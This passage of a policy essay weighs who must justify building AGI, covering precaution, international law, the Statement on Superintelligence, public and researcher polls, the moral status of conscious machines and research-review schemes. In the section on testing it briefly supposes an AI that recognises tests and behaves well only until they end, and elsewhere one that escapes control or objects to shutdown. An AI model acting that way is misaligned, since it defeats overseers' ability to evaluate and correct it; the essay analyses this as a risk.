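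He then concludes that proponents of AGI have to demonstrate that its risks are manageable. That doesn't follow from the wording he gives. A government can act without waiting for certainty and still have to show that the threat is plausible. Other supporters of precaution treat the two demands separately. Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, lists the burden on proponents as a separate tenet from acting under uncertainty. Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) puts a sentence about the burden before wording close to Rio's, and that sentence would be redundant if Rio's wording already placed the burden on proponents.

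Klotz therefore needs a separate reason to put the burden on developers. The evolutionary evidence he offers shows only that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is unproven. He would do better to argue that wrongly building AGI would be far worse than wrongly delaying it, or that developers are best placed to find out whether it is safe. He would also need to define "manageable", which could describe a risk of one in ten or one in a million, and to say what happens if developers fail to meet that standard.

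### Sunstein's objection and the best reply to it

One of the works Klotz cites for his wording is by Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and leading critic of strong precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes the same objection.

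The objection applies well to AGI, because building it might kill people and delaying it might leave people to die of diseases it would have cured. A rule that makes developers prove that building AGI is harmless should also make campaigners for a ban prove that the ban is harmless, which they can't do.

Sunstein himself gives the best reply. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When a risk could be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks a large margin of safety makes sense and regulators need less evidence that the harm is likely, though they should still choose the cheapest way to achieve that safety.

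This means that precaution favors delay. Deaths during a delay are terrible, but the society that survives them can still change its mind, which is impossible after extinction. The reply is weaker if delay could also lead to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that AGI would have stopped. People then have to compare the probabilities of the two possible catastrophes as best they can. The requirement to choose the least burdensome method also means that a government should look for something less drastic than a ban before imposing one.

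Another argument for an unequal burden rests on what happens when people take a risk repeatedly. UEA's *Are Some Risks Just Too Big to Take* describes Dr Read's argument, which uses the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Banks knowingly tolerated risks such as subprime lending, and the system came close to ruin. Read would put the burden on people who want to increase such risks, such as the creators of exotic financial products, rather than on those who want to reduce them.

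A safety standard that sounds strict for a single AGI system can be very lax for a whole programme, because laboratories keep building new systems. If each system has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 50 in a row are all safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

### The case for letting developers go ahead

Some critics of regulation accept that catastrophe would justify precaution but deny that it is a serious prospect. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, but that there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. He thinks regulation aimed at that risk should wait until regulators know more. They also quote Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, who warn that precautionary policies will needlessly hinder AI and undermine economic growth. Castro and McLaughlin think existing or more carefully drawn rules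 could deal with the real problems.

These critics are right that *B* is a real loss, and that regulators who act too early may regulate the wrong thing. Waiting to regulate can have option value, just as waiting to build can. But waiting works only if regulators can still act on what they learn. In the climate negotiations of 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states couldn't wait for conclusive evidence.

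McGinnis's contrast between certain benefits and speculative risks is also weaker for AGI than for the AI people already use. Existing systems have proven benefits, but the benefits of AGI are forecasts, as are its dangers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". Anyone who agrees can accept the threshold rule and still want development to go ahead. People have made many mistakes with cars and electricity, but they survived them and improved the technology. If AI is like that, *H* is modest, the threshold is low, and strict rules would mostly deprive people of the benefits. Critics who call people with this view reckless, and defenders who call the critics Luddites, are skipping the actual disagreement, which is whether people could recover from a failure.

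### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI's existential risk. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
2. It covers AI, because many experts think that AI threatens serious and irreversible harm.
3. It can require governments to act as well as allow them to. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea found that states have to take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
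4. Under human rights law, governments have to protect people's lives from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
5. So governments have to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The claim that precaution applies generally can be disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle, and that at least one scholar limits it to the environment. The human rights argument is stronger in one respect, because a threat doesn't have to be imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered deaths that rising seas might cause in 10 to 15 years. But the committee endorsed precaution when discussing environmental damage, so applying it to AI would extend what the committee endorsed. Human rights law also binds governments, not companies, so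 a laboratory would have the duty only if its government passed a law imposing it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which is different from a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way doesn't yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills beside a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach might be relevant but that it didn't reverse the burden of proof.

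There are some precedents for reversing the burden of proof. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that it wouldn't be hazardous. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued for reversing the burden because the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it. His argument is a good one, but it has no binding force because he was dissenting.

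Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should understand the dangers of their products, and so should have to prove the products safe before putting them on the market. The point about information is persuasive, because a laboratory can examine its own model, training data and failed tests, while outsiders may see only what it chooses to publish. Counting missing evidence against the laboratory gives it a reason to look for evidence and share it, whereas counting it against the critics gives the laboratory a reason to keep bad results to itself.

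This is a reason to make developers provide the evidence, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence must be. Druzin and colleagues would withhold authorisation until people "fully understood" the potential harms, a standard few technologies have ever met. They also apply this standard when a product goes on the market, which would be too late for a system that could escape human control during testing.

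International law may be more useful as a defence for governments that choose to act. On a weaker reading, precaution can justify restricting a product if another country complains, but doesn't oblige a government to restrict it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted dangerous AI could use the same argument, though it would still have to meet its other trade obligations.

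### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence that tens of thousands of people later signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

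As a rule about the burden of proof, this is more complete than Klotz's. Developers have the burden, scientific consensus is the standard of proof, and the prohibition stays unless they meet it. The public also has to agree, so even excellent evidence of safety wouldn't be enough on its own. The text doesn't require developers to show that superintelligence would be beneficial, although the public would be unlikely to support it without expecting some benefit.

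McGinnis argues that regulation should wait because scientists don't agree that AI is an existential danger, while the signatories want superintelligence to wait because scientists don't agree that it would be safe. Each side uses the lack of consensus to support its own default, so only an argument about *H* and *B* can decide between them.

Signatories don't all set the same standard. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, says developers and funders must know that the technology cannot escape human control. Thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doesn't believe anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe. Thezvi asks only that the risk be very low, not zero, so a system could meet that standard and still fail Bengio's.

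Supporters of the prohibition differ on whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says it isn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell's description is accurate if developers could realistically meet the conditions.

### Whether evidence could ever meet the conditions

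Ordinary testing won't be enough to show that a superintelligence is safe. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing disastrously in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only after about 3,000 trials, so engineers would need that many trials without a failure to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. They can do that with a valve, but not with a superintelligence if its first failure might kill them. The trials also wouldn't be independent if the system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

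The evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Researchers might learn enough about how such systems work to predict what they will do, or find that safety methods keep working as systems become more capable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this kind of understanding is a long way off. Nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This suggests that scientists couldn't honestly reach a consensus on safety soon, but it doesn't show that they never could.

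Experts would also have to change their minds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. There can't be a broad consensus that something is safe while more than a third of experts think that. The condition also requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so a sound method wouldn't be enough if they expected a careless company to ignore it.

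A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. The question is fair, because most technologies won public acceptance only after people had used them for years. Medicines and aircraft must pass safety checks before use, but regulators can draw on long experience of similar products and don't need a consensus among all scientists.

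The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to "until proven safe", his summary of the statement's conditions, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Safety researchers need capable systems to study, so a ban on building those systems might also stop them from finding the evidence needed to lift it. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had thought the conditions were meant to make it more acceptable to people like Ball.

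Thezvi thinks that if the sceptics are right that superintelligence is far off, any reasonable version of the prohibition wouldn't affect ordinary AI development for the next few years. The detailed proposal from Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many. The proposal would also prohibit some research on better algorithms, and it aims to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They think the halt could last for decades.

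Ball's worry about how the statement would work in practice is therefore reasonable. Tegmark replied that campaigners against child labour were right to call for a ban before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". That justifies signing a statement of principle, but a law needs the definitions, and most of its drawbacks depend on them. Ball also feared that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarianism, though they think this risk is smaller than under the present course. Those drawbacks belong in *B*, along with delays to cures and inventions.

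Defenders of the prohibition can answer that a very high threshold is correct if failure means extinction. The threshold rule supports them if they also say what evidence would meet that threshold. They could name the body that will judge whether there is a consensus, state the highest risk it may accept, and allow the experiments that could produce the evidence. They could also adopt More's proposal that every restriction include a trigger requiring decision-makers to reconsider it once conditions may have changed. Until they do something like this, developers cannot know how to meet the threshold, and critics have good reason to treat the prohibition as a permanent ban.

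## To whom a justification is owed

Under the Statement on Superintelligence, developers would have to convince both scientists and the public. Klotz adds the machines themselves, though they can't yet ask for anything, because he thinks that people who create a conscious being owe it something. Each group has different grounds for expecting a justification, so one that satisfies one group may not satisfy another. For example, proof that a system works as designed would impress the designers' colleagues, but it wouldn't explain why anyone else should have to live with the risk.

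### Fellow researchers

AI researchers share money, computing power, students and a reputation. If one laboratory promises AGI and fails to deliver it, funders may stop believing the others. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) blames over-promising for several past "winters", when interest in AI collapsed. Researchers are also the most likely to notice when the case for a programme depends on a technical mistake.

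AAAI, a leading AI research society, surveyed its community while a panel of 24 researchers prepared a report on the future of AI research. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% put AGI first. Yet *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, from The Decoder, reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% thought AGI built by private companies should be under public control.

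These answers are compatible because someone can give AGI a lower priority without wanting work on it to stop. A doctor can think that hospitals should put cancer screening ahead of research into extending life and still oppose a ban on that research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% must have put risk and benefit ahead of AGI and also opposed a pause, since 77% and 70% add up to 147%. By the same reasoning, at least 29% must have held both views and wanted public control as well.

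People may oppose a pause for several reasons without being keen on AGI. Salvaggio also reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and somebody who thinks AGI is remote has little reason to stop useful work because of it. Others may think that nobody could enforce a pause, or that researchers can develop safety mechanisms only by continuing their work.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks. Few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a researcher could choose an acceptable balance while hoping to build AGI as soon as that balance was reached. Salvaggio, who helped write the paper on the six traps, reads the figure as support for better-defined goals, but some respondents may have been thinking about danger. AAAI also let people choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% chose reasoning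 and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robots, so the 77% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before general-purpose models could produce the kind of proofs they produce now, so fewer researchers might doubt scaling today.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to nearly 100,000 researchers who had recently published on AI and related fields. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. The idea therefore has support within the field, although the response rate was 7.6% and the sample probably over-represents people who care about such questions.

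About half of respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 29% of all respondents wanted this and about four in ten didn't. People who believe AGI will arrive anyway may see little point in asking whether it should, but the survey can't show whether that belief makes them want faster development.

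Only 3% of researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. But each person was asked for only one worry, and only 11% gave even the most common answer, malicious use. When the 2023 survey asked conference authors for probabilities, many gave catastrophe a substantial chance. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, but their own question doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

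### People exposed to the risk

Developers owe members of the public a justification, even those with no expertise, because developers may put them in danger. Many philosophers think that anyone who exposes other people to a risk owes them reasons they could accept.

T. M. Scanlon gave this idea its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives. Because different people's objections aren't added together, small benefits to millions of people don't outweigh a terrible loss to one.

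Aeroplanes occasionally crash onto people who never fly, and nobody asks those people for permission. But an airline could give them good reasons to accept the risk. The risk to each of them is tiny, they benefit from living in a world with air travel, and inspectors ground unsafe aircraft. It would be unreasonable for them to reject these reasons and insist that nobody fly.

An AGI laboratory would find this harder. Suppose it imposed a 5% risk of death on everybody in return for faster economic growth. A parent could reasonably reject that, because a higher income doesn't make up for a one in twenty chance that her children will die. But if the laboratory expected to cure most diseases, people dying of those diseases could object to stopping it, and their objection would be as serious as hers. In Bostrom's models, too, people with few years left have reason to accept a higher risk than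 the young. Scanlon's test doesn't easily settle this conflict, but under it the laboratory can't answer the parent by saying that people benefit on average.

The test is what people could accept, which may differ from what they do accept, and a company might be tempted to decide for them what they could accept. Public opinion is useful evidence here. If most people hear a company's best reasons and still say no, the company should at least suspect that something is wrong with the reasons. Häggström would go further, since he wants majority consent.

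### Kitcher's informed deliberation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies a similar idea to the choice of what scientists work on. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he describes an ideal of "well-ordered science", in which scientists pursue the questions that well-informed representatives of society would have chosen. The deliberation would go roughly like this:

1. Representatives with different points of view say what they want from research.
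2. Experts explain what each line of research might achieve, and the representatives revise their wishes.
3. The representatives listen to what the others want and why, revise again, and try to agree on priorities.
4. Experts estimate how likely each project is to deliver.
5. The representatives choose an agenda that fits the budget and respects moral limits, such as the rights of people in experiments.

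Kitcher uses this imagined meeting, which doesn't have to take place, as a standard for judging scientists' actual agenda. He opposes letting voters choose projects directly, an arrangement he calls "vulgar democracy".

Representatives with a limited budget would want to know what narrow systems could achieve for the same money as AGI, so Kitcher's procedure would supply the comparison that AI companies usually leave out. Estimating the chances of success would be harder. Many of the people who know the most about AGI are employed by companies trying to build it, so the representatives would need estimates from people with less to gain. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought industry already had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

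Taxpayers can ask a public funder for reasons because they are paying for the research. They can ask a private laboratory only because they share the risk, so it owes them an account of the danger and of what they would get in return. If somebody would rather see the money go to malaria, the company can fairly reply that it is spending its investors' money and not the public's, but that does not answer somebody whom it puts in danger.

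The usual objection to public involvement is that voters and lay panels are poor judges of basic research. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued in 1962 that science advances best when scientists choose their own problems, and that attempts to steer it towards public goals will damage it. In the 1960s, for example, the biologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone, which a panel of taxpayers might well have thought a waste of money. An enzyme from one of those bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, as laboratories now do for medical tests and criminal investigations.

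This is a strong objection to letting panels choose between microbiology projects. Kitcher's experts wouldn't have helped much either, because in the 1960s they couldn't have told the panel what the enzyme would be good for. It is a much weaker objection to asking the public about AGI because, unlike Brock's bacteria, AGI could endanger them. AGI companies also justify their work by its expected results, and people don't need to understand neural networks to say how much they want cures or economic growth, or what risk they would take to get them.

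O'Donovan and colleagues compared the views of experts and lay people by giving researchers questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits, the half of the case that AI companies find easiest to make. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The public may underestimate what AI can do, or researchers may overestimate it because their careers depend on it.

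### What polls have asked

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In the institute's summary, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", which the institute treats as support for the status quo.

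Opposition to expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, was slightly lower, at 57%. That includes 17% who said never and 40% who wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable.

The institute campaigns against superintelligence and, as Hardin notes, released the poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence. This is a reason to check how the institute describes the results, though not to dismiss them. Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who didn't choose the fastest option as an opponent of the race, including the 31% who chose neither that option nor one of those that make up the 64%.

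Independent polls in 2026 found similar unease. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The two 64% figures match by coincidence, since people can think AI is moving too fast and still want AGI eventually. Because 35% were content with the pace or wanted it faster, the institute's 5% seems to greatly understate support for the status quo. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

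CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults in September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 33% saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. If both polls are right, many people who see a high risk of extinction still don't want AI stopped.

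Support for restrictions depends on which restrictions a poll proposes. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. The pollster, Data for Progress, and the two politicians who proposed the bill are progressive, but 63% of Republicans also supported it. These findings are consistent with the CBS result if people distinguish superintelligence from AI in general, or if they see a temporary pause more as slowing down than stopping.

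Opposition to superintelligence isn't new. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters in a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wanted regulation to actively prevent it. The article also said that a few chief executives had decided for everybody else that AGI should exist, and that public debate covered only how to control it. Three years later, Klotz makes much the same complaint about the research literature.

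None of these polls is close to the deliberation that Kitcher describes, because people answered after at most a short description. The Future of Life Institute found that respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This is some evidence against the view that people oppose fast development only because they don't understand AI. When asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second.

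All these polls surveyed Americans, who make up only about 4% of the people a dangerous AGI would threaten. The British figures suggest that people elsewhere also doubt the benefits, but the figures date from 2023 and don't mention AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that AGI's goals exclude most of the people they affect, and a company would do little to fix that even if it persuaded every American.

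### Minds that might be created

A machine could itself be owed a justification only if things could go well or badly for it, which isn't true of a calculator. An AGI might not be conscious, so there may never be a machine that is owed one, but Klotz thinks the possibility of a conscious AGI is serious enough to affect what developers should do now.

Klotz compares developers to parents. Both bring a being into existence without its consent, shape how it thinks, and are responsible for the conditions in which it lives. Good parents want their children to have good lives as well as to be useful or obedient. He concludes that developers would owe a conscious AGI the same concern, and should ask whether creating it would be in its own interest. Alignment wouldn't settle that question, because an AGI could do everything its makers wanted and still be miserable.

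Klotz takes the comparison from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. In a 2015 paper, they argue that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if there is some relevant difference between them. An AI could in principle have the same kind of mind and social life as a human, and then there would be no such difference, because being made of silicon or created by us wouldn't count. They imagine an owner who decides to scrap a robot with a human-like mind because he would rather spend the money for its upkeep on a magazine subscription, and who tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Most people would find that monstrous, and Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creating a being gives us extra duties to it and no right to dispose of it.

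The comparison with parents fails in one important way, because developers can largely choose what a machine will want. A company might build one that wants only to serve its customers. Fulfilling all the machine's wishes might not justify building it that way, since we wouldn't excuse someone who had brainwashed a child into loving servitude. Asking the machine whether it was content wouldn't help much either, because the company's training would have shaped its answer.

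The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would stop much earlier. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness. He fears a second "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that feel bad. The first came with the evolution of animals that can suffer. Software is easy to copy, so a single mistake could be repeated on an enormous scale. If a system had a one in a thousand chance of being able to suffer, and a company ran a million copies, the expected number of copies able to suffer would be 1,000.

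Metzinger's moratorium would cover an AGI programme only if the programme knowingly risked making something conscious, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness for judging when that is the case. A company could avoid the moratorium by insisting that its models feel nothing, while a cautious regulator might apply it to every large model. A moratorium that broad would also delay any benefits to people, so its supporters would have to explain how they weigh a small chance of suffering in machines against treatable suffering in humans.

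The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that we have a duty not to make machines to which we would owe anything. Such machines would take time and money away from people who need it, and treating machines as persons might lead us to treat people as less than human. She thinks nobody should build conscious machines, so she isn't defending cruelty to them. Klotz thinks somebody will probably build them anyway, and replies that her advice doesn't help in that case. That's true, but her argument still counts against starting a programme.

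These arguments depend on consciousness to different degrees. Metzinger's fails if machines can't be conscious, because then they can't suffer. Part of Bryson's still holds, since people could neglect each other for the sake of machines that feel nothing. Klotz also appeals to Kant, who held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means, and a machine might be rational without being conscious. Klotz cites John Danaher too, who thinks a machine deserves moral status if it consistently behaves like beings that already have it. On that view nobody has to settle what the machine feels, but a company could create or remove its own duties to the machine by changing how the machine behaves.

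Even if an AGI were conscious, it isn't obvious that creating it could wrong it. Suppose a company can launch a machine this year whose life will include some distress but be worth living overall, or wait a year and launch a different, happier one. Waiting wouldn't be better for the first machine, because it would never exist. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in 1984.

One answer is that we can wrong somebody without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who accept money to conceive a child who will be the buyer's slave. The child's life might be worth living, and he wouldn't have existed without the sale, but his parents have surely wronged him. A company that built conscious machines to sell as workers would be uncomfortably close to Kavka's couple. The wrong would be even clearer if a machine's life were not worth living, since nobody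 could then say that it had benefited from existing.

David Benatar, whom Klotz also cites, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. His argument would count against creating a conscious AGI, but it would count equally against having children, so few people will accept it as a reason to stop AGI in particular.

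Klotz's own reason is that general intelligence may lead those who have it to endanger themselves, which would keep an AGI from flourishing. The evolutionary evidence doesn't establish this. Even if it did, many members of a species that eventually destroys itself can have good lives, as Klotz accepts. Humans have lived with the threat of nuclear war since the 1940s, and hardly anyone thinks their parents wronged them by having them. How a company treats a conscious machine will probably matter far more to the machine than how long its kind lasts.

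Treating a conscious AGI well could conflict with what the company building it owes the public. To keep AGI under human control, developers may have to confine it, deceive it during tests, and switch it off if it seems dangerous. A conscious machine might have good reason to object to all of this. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against building machines whose moral status is unclear. That would avoid the conflict, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AGI would be such a machine.

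## How funders and reviewers can require reasons

Most people who are owed an explanation of why researchers are building AGI cannot make them give one. Funders, conference organisers and governments can, because researchers need their money, approval or permission. Several have required researchers to write about the benefits and harms of their work, and some have published accounts of what happened.

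### Broader impacts at the National Science Foundation

Since 1997, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has judged grant proposals on their intellectual merit (what a project could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it could do for society). Every applicant therefore has to name a benefit, which is part of what Klotz wants from research programmes.

The second criterion, broader impacts, counts for less than the first, intellectual merit. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policies, reported a survey of NSF staff in which 61% gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Staff may give broader impacts less weight partly because they find them hard to judge. In the survey, 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so of broader impacts. The board recommended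 sharpening the definitions and renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits".

The new name would suit the criterion, because applicants mostly describe the good their work might do. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, points out that funders tend to word their criteria in terms of public benefit and the needs of society, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

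Congress tried to correct this through the U.S. Code, which gave NSF's director until 9 August 2024 to require applicants to discuss any applicable ethical and societal considerations and to factor these into the review. In late August 2024, a few weeks after the deadline, NSF asked the public how to do this.

The replies disagreed about who should judge the answers. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, argued in its *Washington Update* that NSF should assess ethical and security risks in a separate process, because it chooses panel members for their knowledge of a scientific field and they may not be able to assess those risks. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, thought that adding one or two suitable people to each existing panel would take less time. It also suggested asking applicants how their work could harm society and how well qualified they are to prevent that.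 The survey of NSF staff supports FASEB's worry about expertise, but extra panel members could provide that expertise without a second process.

NSF has since turned to other reforms. In July, it proposed replacing its entire guide for applicants (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). In September, Stone, the official carrying out the director's duties, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026) that some funding calls would let researchers pursue progress "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". If NSF applies those words literally, broader impacts will matter even less in those calls.

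### Impact statements at AI conferences

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference went further than NSF by requiring authors to include a statement in every paper about their work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors could write that a statement was "not applicable", and about a tenth wrote that or something equivalent.

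| Subject of the paper | Share that opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Only two of the 100 earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned a possible harm. A year after the last of those papers, 90% of NeurIPS authors wrote something about the consequences of their work, including three-quarters of the theorists, whom the organisers had explicitly excused.

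The broader impact statements were often thin. The median statement was 138 words long and the shortest was two. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Counting synonyms is crude, because an author can use "negative" to say that there are no negative effects. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, describes the official guidance for authors as limited. Two unofficial guides filled some of the gap.

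The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It is serious work, but OpenAI had already trained the model, so the statement could inform decisions about releasing GPT-3 but not about building it.

NeurIPS also let reviewers send papers to ethics experts. The organisers said little publicly about rejections on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues think it plausible that the statements influenced which papers reviewers flagged, but that is hard for outsiders to check.

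In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included questions such as "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?", and authors could discuss these impacts anywhere in the paper. Ashurst and colleagues think nobody can judge the full potential of impact statements from a single year in which authors had few examples to follow. That is fair, and it means NeurIPS abandoned the experiment before learning much from it. Neither the statement nor the checklist required authors to explain why their project was a better use of effort than another.

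A newer study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), tests whether reviewers' objections change the research itself. Reviewers for ICLR, another leading conference, can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. They flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere, and compared each ICLR submission with the later version by hand.

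| What changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change their methods and procedures. They often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

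The 83% doesn't measure how often authors ignored good advice, because some flags are mistaken and some concern precautions the authors had already taken, as in six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined closely. The researchers also couldn't count projects that authors gave up because of a flag. They didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of the 76 papers with real changes might have changed anyway. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because authors have already collected the data and run the experiments by the time reviewers see a paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and want authors to disclose earlier flags when they submit to another conference.

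### Withholding the money

At Stanford University, researchers who win a grant from the AI institute don't receive the money until they have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then the principles that people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put those principles into practice.
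2. The institute selects the proposals it wants to fund and sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science.
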